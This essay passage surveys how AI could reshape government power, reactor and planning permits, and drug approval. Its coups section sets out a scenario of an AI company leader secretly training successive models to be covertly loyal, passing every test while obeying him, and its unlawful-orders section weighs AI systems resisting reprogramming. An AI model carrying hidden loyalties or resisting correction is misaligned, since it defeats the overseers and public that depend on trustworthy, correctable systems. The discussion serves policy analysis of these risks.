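Checking a random sample would reveal those mistakes, and Caputo recommends that agencies treat mass decisions as a statistical system whose error and bias they can estimate. Suppose the AI decides 100,000 claims. Reviewing them all at 20 a day would occupy about 23 officials for a year, but one official could check 400 random claims in 20 days. If 3% were wrong, she would find about 12 errors, and could conclude that the true rate was probably between 1.3% and 4.7%. With that estimate, the agency could judge whether the system is roughly as good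 as its makers promised, and stop it if it isn't.

But nearly 3,000 wrong decisions would still stand. Some people the system wrongly refused would appeal, if they understood the decision and had the time, but hardly anyone appeals against money or a permit they should not have received. Ilves and colleagues ask whether the right to a human decision should come with a longer wait or a charge, to prevent overuse. Either would save reviewers' time but would also deter the people best placed to spot a wrong refusal.

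## Who would control an automated government

A reviewer with 14 seconds for each file can't protect claimants from wrong decisions or the public from her own superiors. Officials limit what leaders can do because leaders depend on them to carry out orders. The discretion that let one supervisor delay the insulin approval also lets a civil servant delay an unlawful instruction. Harry Truman said that Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president "and nothing will happen", and expected him to find the job frustrating for that reason.

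American law protects federal employees who refuse to break it, and those who obey an illegal order may face prosecution under a later president. Some officials also expose wrongdoing. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up. An AI system has no such reasons to resist or leak unless its designers supply them, and the designers will want it to keep government secrets. Leaders may therefore prefer to give AI their most controversial work.

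The best-known American case of officials refusing a president's order came in 1973, when Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. His attorney general and deputy attorney general refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals delayed the dismissal by only a few hours, but the public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency. An AI system that refused without telling anyone would have caused only the delay.

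Officials also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that helping a president carry out his programme has real benefits, and disagree among themselves about how large a role AI should have in government.

### The president's preferences in every office

Under unitary executive theory, the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. *Trump v. Slaughter*, the 2026 decision on dismissing agency heads, moved the law towards this view. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who is sympathetic to the theory, says in Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) that the decision, on its broadest reading, "supercharges presidential power".

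A president's legal right to control nearly 3 million employees is of limited use when he can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that AI could remove this limit. An administration could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then have it check every memo and recommendation in every agency against his predicted preferences. The model could compare a rule on wetland permits with his energy policy even if he had never thought about wetlands. Staff would occasionally show him a few of the model's decisions and correct it based on his responses.

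In early 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees offering them a way to resign, and DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. After a later email asked employees what they had achieved that week, DOGE used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein points out that the same technology could look for dissent in any message on a government system. DOGE's use of AI is evidence that an administration will use it to judge its staff, but there is no comparable evidence of a model steering agencies' decisions. Rozenshtein thinks current tools would be enough for that, yet in May 2026 he and his co-authors wrote that AI had still not fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

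A model built to copy the president's preferences in every office would have to invent many of them, because he has no opinion on most of the questions those offices decide. Whoever trained it would have a great deal of influence over policy that nobody had voted for. This weakens the defence that such a model might seem more democratic because the whole country elects the president, which Rozenshtein raises himself and calls the absurd but logical conclusion of the theory. Courts would offer some protection, because an agency has to justify a new rule on the evidence, and matching the model's output would be a poor reason. They would help less with decisions that seldom reach a judge, such as which firms to inspect.

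Rozenshtein also expects AI to increase presidents' power. Congress set harsh penalties for many offences on the assumption that prosecutors would pursue only the serious cases. If software could find every visa overstay and start proceedings automatically, the same statutes would punish far more people than Congress intended. A president could also use a list of every violation to prosecute only his opponents. Fast attacks by hostile AI would give presidents grounds to declare more national emergencies, which would expand their powers further. The United States already has more than 40 such emergencies in force. Military uses of AI would be particularly hard to oversee, because Congress would have to understand an opaque model whose workings the government had also classified.

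### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues also worry that AI could make government too powerful, but they think it could just as well make government too weak. They draw on the "narrow corridor", Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty lasts only while the state and society keep each other in balance. A state that is too strong for its society becomes a "despotic Leviathan" and suppresses its people, while one that is too weak is an "absent Leviathan", unable to keep order or protect anyone's rights.

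AI could push a country towards despotism by making people easier to observe. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, which is why they register births and require companies to file accounts. Police now usually look at camera footage after someone reports a crime, but a model could watch every camera all the time. Once monitoring is cheap, a government can enforce its existing rules more strictly and begin to watch activities it used to ignore. If software also replaces the officials who judge individual cases, the few people who configure it control the decisions.

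The same technology could help people to hide by creating complicated financial structures or fake identities, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could generate more activity than any agency can follow. Organisations made up of thousands of AI agents might also outperform traditional institutions, including government departments, which would give people less reason to rely on the state or accept its authority. Hostile groups could use AI to disrupt elections or organise an insurgency. Digital payments have already helped to suppress black markets in India, while cryptocurrencies have given money launderers new options.

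Bullock and colleagues do not estimate which way a country is more likely to go. It probably depends on who adopts AI first, and a country could go both ways at once. A government that buys AI late and from a few suppliers might have little power over those suppliers but still be able to track its own employees. The history behind the theory is better established than the forecast. Researchers have linked factory employment to democracy, for instance, because industrial workers could organise in large numbers and were hard to suppress. The claim that AI will shift the balance as far as industrialisation did is an argument by analogy.

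One proposed remedy is technology that lets an agency get an answer from encrypted records without reading them. A benefits office could confirm that a claimant's income is below the limit without seeing her bank statements. Other proposed remedies are to keep people in the roles that need judgement and accountability, use AI systems to help citizens tell government what they want, and try new institutions locally before introducing them nationally.

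These remedies can conflict. Encryption that protects people from an overbearing state also makes it harder for a weak state to catch criminals. Bullock and colleagues suggest letting the authorities break privacy in closely defined circumstances, but a leader who wanted to dominate the country would try to get that power.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

A government could also stop serving its people without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes this case, arguing that elections are only part of the reason governments look after citizens. Governments also need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. A state that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who come from the population and may refuse to fire on it.

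AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens. If AI systems produced most of the country's output, the government could live on taxes from the companies that own them. Automated police and weapons would not sympathise with protesters, and a government able to predict unrest could stop it before it began. If AI also drafted and interpreted the law, statutes might become too complex for anyone to use without its help. This could happen without any government wanting it, if each automated because it was cheaper or because a rival country had.

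For a time, life might seem better. Crime and petty corruption could fall, services could improve, and elections would still take place. But citizens would have less and less to withhold from a government that ignored them. The closest existing case is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Such governments tend to be less accountable because they can fund themselves and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing the public.

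Apart from that comparison, the case is theoretical, and its main condition has not yet been met. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of American GDP for over a century. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates a related process in which repeated crises use up the experts and money that institutions need to plan ahead. In the simulation, human institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These figures follow from the equations he chose, so they are not evidence about how long a real government would take.

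People might notice what was happening and vote to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies profiting from automation would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that countries that held back would fall behind those that didn't. If voters instead had the government tax AI and share out the money, they would depend on the state for their income, which would give the state power over them when it needed them least.

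The strongest objection is that a vote counts the same whether or not the voter is useful to the state. Retired people do little paid work and receive large government payments, yet politicians court them because they turn out to vote. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Neither case is decisive, because pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and Norway still taxes its citizens heavily. But both suggest that established elections can protect people whom the state does not need, at least for decades. The argument is more worrying for dictatorships, where dependence on the population is the main check on rulers. In a democracy, losing that dependence would do most of its harm only after it had also weakened elections.

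Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the loss of human influence, for instance by measuring how complex legislation has become and how much of it AI writes. They also propose taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome a limit is, the more people will try to get round it. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of influence.

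### Taking power with few helpers

Someone could also deliberately use automation to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) reports over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in mature democracies. Plotters need soldiers to take part or at least stand aside, and soldiers often refuse. A head of state would need hardly any supporters if his army and civil service consisted of AI systems that obeyed him personally.

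The leader of an AI company might control an automated government without holding office. He could direct the company's AI systems to train the next generation to serve him in secret, and that generation would train its successors in the same way. If the company had already replaced its human researchers, perhaps nobody would notice. Governments and armies would eventually buy systems that passed every test but still obeyed him.

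A small group could also keep the best AI to itself. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level worker. This estimate is very rough, but even 1 million copies would be a huge staff for one person. The copies could look for legal loopholes, hack military communications or plan a propaganda campaign.

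A president could seize power without robots or a sudden attack. He could use an automated government workforce to win elections by large margins, prosecute opponents selectively and replace the electoral commission's staff with software that follows his orders. By the time he dissolved the legislature, there might be nobody left who could stop him.

This is a scenario, and Davidson and colleagues said in 2025 that it would require AI far more capable than any then available. The evidence for the individual steps is uneven. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, though Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to detect at the time. They expect fewer companies to compete at the frontier as costs rise. But they report that more than 20 groups had trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades, and rivals with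 similar AI could keep one another in check. Secrecy already limits scrutiny, since Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's estimate of how fast the company is progressing.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Soldiers have a duty to reject illegal orders, and Shulman told 80,000 Hours that AI systems that replace them should have the same duty. These systems would also have to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, because otherwise a general could retrain them to obey an illegal order, such as one to attack parliament. Davidson and colleagues want developers to write such rules into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and into their contracts with governments, which a president cannot change alone.

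An AI system built to refuse unlawful orders would have to decide which orders are unlawful, and that can be difficult. Shulman points to crises in Latin America in which the president and the congress each claimed to be acting legally and the army picked a side. AI soldiers would face the same choice. A system that refused whenever someone disputed an order's legality would halt much of government, because opponents dispute most important policies. One workable rule might be to obey the courts, since a court order is easier to recognise than a breach of the constitution, but a leader could then try to capture the courts first. Making systems resist reprogramming also creates a problem, because engineers need to be able to correct dangerous faults, and a system would have to tell their changes from a plotter's.

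Someone also has to check that the rules are actually built into the system. Shulman suggests that rival parties audit it together and that a large supermajority approve its principles. His model is the US Federal Election Commission, which has members from both parties. Such a body can easily deadlock, since the commission needs four of its six members to agree before it can act. Since *Slaughter*, the president may also be able to dismiss members of an audit body inside the executive branch, so auditors who answered to Congress would probably be safer. Davidson and colleagues also propose buying military AI from several suppliers and spreading command of it, so that neither a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems nor a single commander would be enough for a coup.

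### Legislatures, courts and more frequent elections

Congress and the courts would need AI of their own to keep up with automated agencies. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could report abuses to Congress automatically. They also ask whether judges could get tools that let them intervene before an automated agency has finished acting, because an injunction is little use against an action that takes three minutes. They do not claim to have answers. Rozenshtein suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technical subjects, and creating an inspector general for AI with access to classified systems. But members of Congress who understand a system may still choose not to challenge a president from their own party.

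Shulman also suggests holding elections more often while technology is changing very fast. If change were ten times faster than now, a four-year term would contain as much of it as forty years do today. Voters would need an election about every five months to have as much control over the same amount of change as they do now. Wiblin pointed out that the United States would need a constitutional amendment to do this, whereas a majority in the British Parliament could call early elections. A British majority could also stop calling them.

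Frequent elections would have other drawbacks. Most of the effect of a conversation with a persuasive chatbot fades within about a month, so these conversations would matter more if the next election were always near. A government with five months in office also could not finish an ordinary regulation unless rulemaking became much faster.

Expiry dates might achieve some of the same control with less disruption. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress should have to authorise the government's most capable AI systems before agencies deploy them, and that emergency declarations should lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. He doubts that Congress could pass such limits, because a president can veto them. But if a president signed a law under which each authorisation expired, later presidents could not use the veto to keep the power. They would need a majority of both houses to renew it, whereas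 Congress now needs two thirds of both houses to take a power away from an unwilling president.

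## Permits and licences for reactors, buildings and infrastructure

Reactors, bridges and house extensions go through much the same government approval process. The applicant prepares a file, which waits until reviewers are free. Experts then examine it and ask questions, and neighbours and other agencies comment. An official or a commission decides, and opponents may sue. AI can do much of the reading and writing, but it has little effect on notice periods or court schedules.

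### How much faster the whole can get

A simple formula shows how much time AI could save. Let T be the time an approval takes now, p the share of that time that AI speeds up, and s how many times faster that share becomes. The new total is:

T' = T × ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, also applies to approvals. In an invented example, an approval takes 40 months and AI speeds up only the preparation and the expert review.

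| Part of the approval | Months now | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application | 12 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Waiting in a queue | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert review | 12 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Hearings and consultation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lawsuits | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 18.4 | 16.2 |

Preparation and review take 24 of the 40 months, so p is 0.6. If AI made them ten times faster, the total would fall to 40 × (0.4 + 0.06), or 18.4 months, and the steps AI doesn't speed up would grow from 40% of the time to 87%. Making the AI ten times faster again would save only about two more months, and no further speedup could bring the total below 16 months. Halving the length of the hearings would save three months.

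The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the other steps stay the same. This is not quite right for queues. Reviewers who finish sooner shorten the queue, but if AI also makes applications easier to write, more people will apply, and the queue may grow.

### A reactor licence draft in one day

Some of the best-documented tests of AI in permitting are in nuclear power. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had written a 208-page part of a reactor licence application in one day, a job that the department said typically takes a team four to six weeks. The tool converted a safety analysis from the format the department uses to authorise demonstration reactors into the format the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires for commercial ones.

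Four to six weeks is 20 to 30 working days, so s was between 20 and 30 for this step. But the day covers only generating the text. An expert then checked it for accuracy, consistency, missing information, grammar and structure. Other experts had already written instructions for each stage, such as requiring the tool to cite its sources. If the check took a week, which is only a guess, the step was three to five times faster including the check.

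The expert found the draft "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The draft was one chapter of an application, and it described a generic gas-cooled reactor that nobody is applying to build. Because the tool worked from preliminary safety documents, the draft had gaps, many of which the tool flagged. The tool also had trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. A safety limit is a value that a reactor must never exceed, while an operating range covers the values at which it normally runs. Confusing the two could lead an engineer to treat a dangerous temperature as routine.

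*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) covers the mistakes in more detail. It describes an earlier test at Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre for nuclear energy, in which a Microsoft tool wrote the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a small test reactor. The laboratory's nuclear safety analysts estimated that starting from the draft would save about half the time of writing the chapter by hand, but they did not time either method.

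The analysts found that the draft described safety systems from other kinds of reactor, such as control with boric acid. It gave the reactor's heat output as 600 megawatts, although the test facility can only host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. It left out important values and repeated itself. Some passages contained leftover instructions or messages between the AI agents. These problems arose partly because the tool could not read tables or images and the hypothetical design lacked some of the numbers.

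The laboratory also used an old model, GPT-4o, because the government's secure cloud offered only OpenAI's GPT-4 series. When the researchers gave the same prompt to two newer chatbots, ChatGPT averaged 3.3 out of 5 for quality and Claude got full marks, against 2.5 for the Microsoft tool. The errors in the laboratory's draft therefore don't reliably show how current models would perform, but they give a fair idea of what an agency can expect if its purchasing rules limit it to models a generation old.

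Companies already use AI to help prepare permit applications. Bill Gates, who founded the reactor company TerraPower, said in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check its designs and help with paperwork such as NRC permits, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). Jackson Harter, a scientist at the Idaho laboratory, told the same outlet that AI gets an expert 70 to 90% of the way, and that the expert remains responsible for the result. If the expert has to do the remaining 10 to 30% by hand, the work goes at most about 3 to 10 times faster, and checking the AI's part reduces that gain.

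The exact speed of AI drafting matters less to the total approval time than it seems to. Halving the drafting time already achieves half of the maximum possible saving from faster drafting, so further improvement in the AI can at most double that saving.

### Questions and answers between company and regulator

Much of a reactor review consists of formal written questions from the NRC and the company's answers. The American company NuScale Power received more than 4,000 questions during its application for design approval, on which it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour. A round typically takes 60 to 90 days, because NRC managers check the questions before they go out and the company has to prepare a formal reply.

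In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues at Argonne and Idaho national laboratories modelled how AI could shorten reviews by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They estimated that a conventional review takes 42 months. They estimated that this would fall to 21 months if the company and the NRC each used AI internally but still wrote to each other in the usual way, and to 15 months if their AI agents also exchanged routine questions directly, with people approving the formal ones.

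The questions that take longest in their model concern new kinds of technology. The table shows where the time goes.

| Part of the review | AI within each organisation | AI agents also exchange questions |
|---|---|---|
| Work before the application | 6 months | 6 months |
| Questions handled side by side | 129 days | 104 days |
| Six rounds of follow-up, one after another | 312 days | 162 days |
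| Total | about 21 months | about 15 months |

Each follow-up round includes 15 days of physics simulation and seven days of expert review. Passing the papers between the two organisations normally adds 30 days, or five if AI agents do it. In the model, AI drafts an answer to a follow-up question in six hours, but the simulation still takes 15 days, so an instant draft would save no time. When Dave and colleagues tried pessimistic and optimistic assumptions about how much labour AI could replace, the cost changed a great deal but the timeline stayed the same.

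These figures are estimates, and the five-day handover is the most important one. It is based on a demonstration in which AI agents played both sides in a mock review of fault-detection software and settled two rounds of questions in under two minutes. Real companies and regulators may want lawyers to read the questions and answers before they go on the record. The model also assumes the NRC keeps enough experts. By its figures, if the experts cleared questions at half the assumed pace, the 15 months would become nearly 20, longer than the 18 months the president has ordered.

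Other researchers are trying to shorten the simulations. A team at the University of Wyoming is using a language model to link existing programs that calculate how heat moves through nuclear fuel, pass data between them and catch common errors, without changing the programs or the physics. If this works, it would speed up one of the steps that faster writing does not.

### The regulator's claim of months saved

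In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said that AI was shortening the agency's reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). She is in a position to know, but the NRC's other accounts of its AI work make it hard to judge how much time AI is saving.

Most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) uses of AI were still pilots, according to a statement reported in FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The best-known tool is SimplifAI, an internal chatbot that answers questions from the NRC's own documents. Staff also use Microsoft's Copilot to look for precedents and compare documents, and the agency has tried its own chatbot in the review of an application for a uranium enrichment plant, according to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*. These uses save reading time. In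 September the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said she hoped to hear in a year's time that reviewers were finding information faster, Wilkinson reports.

The NRC measures its licensing work by how long reviews take and how closely they keep to schedule. Anything that speeds up a review improves these measures, including a simpler application or a new manager, so they cannot isolate the effect of AI. A better test would compare the staff hours spent on similar reviews under the same rules, some done with AI and some without.

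The NRC now also takes at least 15% off its estimates of how long a review will take and how much staff time it will need. So a review that finishes on schedule today may be faster than one that finished on schedule two years ago, whether or not anyone used AI.

### What the law changed

The NRC was already getting faster without AI. Dave and colleagues cite process improvements that cut staff hours by 35% and schedules by 40% for changes to the licences of operating reactors. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes savings of up to eight months on construction permit schedules to steps such as running parts of a review in parallel. Ordinary management can therefore achieve a saving of "months".

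In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which directs the NRC to speed up the licensing of reactors and fuels. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within 12. The order also gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and led to the agency's reorganisation. Within a year of the order, the NRC had renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in under 12 months, its fastest review of that kind, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). It had also issued a construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming.

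The order changed fees as well as schedules. The NRC recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates and charges them by the hour, about $318 in 2025, so a slow review brought in more than a quick one. Since October 2026 the agency has capped what it can charge for many reviews. It has matched its target schedules to the 12- and 18-month limits but left binding deadlines to a future regulation, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026).

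In October 2026 the NRC also finished a rule that lets companies reuse analysis and test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has already tested. *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the agency expects this to make reviews more efficient while it still judges each project's safety for itself. Under a pilot programme, companies can build some test reactors with the Energy Department's authorisation and no NRC licence, and the department promises to fast-track those designs if their makers later want to sell them commercially. In terms of the formula, such an exemption removes a step, which saves more time than speeding it up with software.

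It is hard to divide the credit between the law and AI, because each reinforces the other. Trey Lauderdale, whose company Atomic Canyon sells AI trained on more than 50 million pages of NRC documents, told Axios that AI would play "a key role" in meeting the new deadlines (*AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing*, 2025). He has a product to sell, but a tight deadline gives an agency a reason to try new tools.

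AI has also influenced the law through its demand for electricity. Another of Trump's orders from May 2025 refers to "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" and calls for ten new large reactors to be under construction by 2030. So far, AI has probably sped up reactor licensing more by increasing political support for new electricity supply than by helping to process applications.

Changing the rules has itself been slow. The order's 18-month deadline for rewriting the regulations passed in November 2026. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had said in September that the work would go on "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

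### Environmental reviews

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, American agencies must study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. Much of this work is gathering earlier studies and writing long documents, so it looks well suited to AI. The clearest savings so far, though, have come from shortening the documents. In 2023 Congress limited most full reviews to 150 pages and two years.

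The NRC followed the same approach for Triso-X, a planned factory for reactor fuel. NRC (2026) says its staff finished the environmental review with 40% fewer resources. It credits a wider effort to shorten documents and timelines while still meeting every requirement, and does not mention AI. The agency has also proposed narrowing what such reviews cover.

AI drafting makes it somewhat harder to keep documents short, because people who fear a lawsuit are tempted to write more when drafting is easy, as with the preambles to rules. The analysts in Idaho complained that their tool's draft was too wordy and went into detail where they wanted only an overview. A page limit stops drafts from growing this way and gives reviewers less to read.

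### Planning permission in England

England is an example of what AI can do for ordinary building projects. Local councils there decide most planning applications, normally within eight weeks for small projects and 13 for large ones. Much of the information that determines which rules apply to a site, such as the boundary of a conservation area, exists only in old paper maps and scanned documents.

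In June 2025 the British government announced Extract, a tool built on Google's Gemini that turns these records into digital data. In trials at three councils it processed a record in about three minutes, compared with the one to two hours it usually takes by hand. That is a speedup (s) of 20 to 40 times, about the same as in the American licence test.

The effect on an applicant's waiting time is much smaller. Even if an officer had to look up several records for one application, the saving would be a few hours out of eight weeks. Councils have to give the public 21 days to comment, so even software that did everything else instantly could not bring the decision time below three weeks. The larger gain may come before anyone applies, if digital maps help people avoid plans that a council would refuse.

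People can use AI to object to British planning applications, as they do with American rules. In November 2025 a solicitor told the Guardian that his firm had seen AI-written objections citing court cases and appeal decisions that did not exist. Council officers have to check whether each citation is real before dismissing it, and the councillors who vote on an application may not know that the citations need checking.

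### Whether speed costs safety

Critics of faster licensing say that the time spent on licensing makes reactors safe. Sofia Guerra, who supports nuclear power, co-wrote a critical report for the AI Now Institute, a research group sceptical of the technology industry. In the institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, she says that "it's safe because we spend a lot of time doing the licensing" and because engineers learn from what goes wrong. The institute wants the government to ban all use of generative AI in nuclear permitting. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that even minute errors could lead to widespread exposure to radiation.

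Some of the research behind that proposal dates from 2024, and models have become much more accurate since. People also make mistakes in 208-page documents. A ban would be easier to justify if reviewers were more likely to miss AI errors than human ones. They might be, because errors in fluent, well-organised text are easy to overlook. The confusion between safety limits and operating ranges is a worrying example, because the number may be correct and only its label wrong.

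A regulator can also reduce scrutiny by changing the standard instead of the schedule. American radiation rules have assumed that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe minimum, and have required operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable given the cost. Trump's order told the NRC to replace both principles. Critics of the old approach say evidence of harm below 100 millisieverts, several decades' worth of natural background radiation, is weak or inconclusive. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that international scientific bodies have repeatedly reviewed the alternatives and kept the old approach because there is no good human data for a safe threshold. AI that checked applications perfectly would not settle this dispute, because it would check them against whichever standard the NRC chose.

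The October rule on reusing data drew nearly 140 separate comments. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, warned that military data might be secret and that the accepted level of risk differs between military and civilian reactors. The NRC answered that it would still review every application independently and that the rule did not transfer any NRC powers to another agency. It also added a passage to the rule stating that safety standards had not changed.

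The NRC says that experts check everything its AI tools produce. "We're always validating, always looking at the outputs," its chief enterprise architect, Nicholas Buggs, said in March (FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*). Carusone has said the agency must achieve its gains without compromising the quality or independence of its decisions.

These answers promise that the agency will keep reviewing, but the quality of a review depends on who does it. The NRC has been losing staff. Bradley Crowell, one of its commissioners, told senators in May that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. Congress's audit office, GAO (2026), reports that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations it had prioritised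 in May 2025. One of GAO's continuing concerns is whether the NRC has enough knowledgeable staff to review licences.

An experienced reviewer has seen hundreds of limits and ranges, so she might notice if the two were swapped. A new reviewer relying on the NRC's chatbot may not, and she will have less time per file if applications arrive faster. The NRC could measure this risk before it relies more on these tools. Its archive holds decades of applications whose flaws reviewers have already found. Staff could put known errors into copies of old files, give them to reviewers with and without AI, and count how many errors each group missed.

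## Approving medicines

Medicines are the hardest test for forecasts of faster approval, because most of the time is spent learning what the drug does, not doing paperwork. Engineers can calculate most of what a reactor will do before it is built, but a company has to test a new drug in people and wait to see how it affects them.

### How long each step takes

Companies test a drug on people in three phases before the FDA reviews the results.

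| Step | People | Typical length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2: signs that it works, side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3: whether it beats the alternative | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |
| FDA review | None | 10 to 12 months | |

The trial figures come from the FDA, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The review time comes from Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026). The drug industry's American lobby group says a drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, including the laboratory work.

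If the three shares are right, only 6 or 7% of the drugs that enter trials get through them. But regulators approve around 12% of those that enter, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, so the Phase 3 figure is probably too low. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Ruxandra Teslo, 2026) puts average Phase 3 success at about 58%, which would raise the share that gets through trials to 13%, before the FDA rejects any.

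The FDA's review takes at most a tenth of the time needed to develop a medicine and get it approved, so even an instant review would shorten a ten-year process by at most a year.

### Two forecasts

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The 5 to 10 years would begin once there are millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run experiments by directing people and laboratory robots.

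Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. Scientists could also have made many of them earlier. They had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei therefore thinks AI could make such discoveries ten times as often, but he doubts it could make them a hundred times as often, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of earlier ones. He expects a drug that works very well to take about a year from start to finish.

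Amodei has a commercial interest in this forecast. Anthropic has since opened its own laboratory, and drug companies see it as a possible rival, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). Aliza Apple, who runs a programme at Eli Lilly that shares its AI models with smaller firms, said talk of AI curing all disease overstates what it can do now, and she would like to see the companies cure one disease first.

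In the 2028 chapter of *AI 2027*, new medicines arrive every week and move through the FDA at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed". By then officials accept nearly everything the AI recommends, so the FDA is one of the few institutions still slowing anything down. Most diseases have cures by late 2029, which means trials must have become far shorter than they are now.

### Better candidates

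Drug companies report the clearest gains from AI in the work done before human trials. Novo Nordisk says it now needs about three rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule instead of eight, and that each round takes four weeks instead of eight, which would cut the work from 64 weeks to about 12. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, says it chooses a candidate for development in 12 to 18 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods (Heffernan 2026, *AI is finding drugs faster*). By the company's own comparison, AI saves one to three years of the 10 to 15 it takes to develop a drug.

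If AI produces better drug candidates, they should also fail less often, but there is little evidence yet that they do. One count found that 129 AI-enabled drugs had entered human trials by March 2026 and that 78% succeeded in Phase 1, somewhat above the usual rate. Phase 2 matters more because it tests whether a drug seems to work. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (2026) gives a Phase 2 success rate of 45% for companies built around AI, against 29% for the industry, but on limited data. An earlier analysis found no advantage. Even Ren Feng, chief scientist at the AI drug developer Insilico, says that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate because too few have finished late trials (City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026)).

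If the 45% figure held, about 50% more drugs would reach Phase 3 from the same number of Phase 2 trials. Each trial would still take as long as before.

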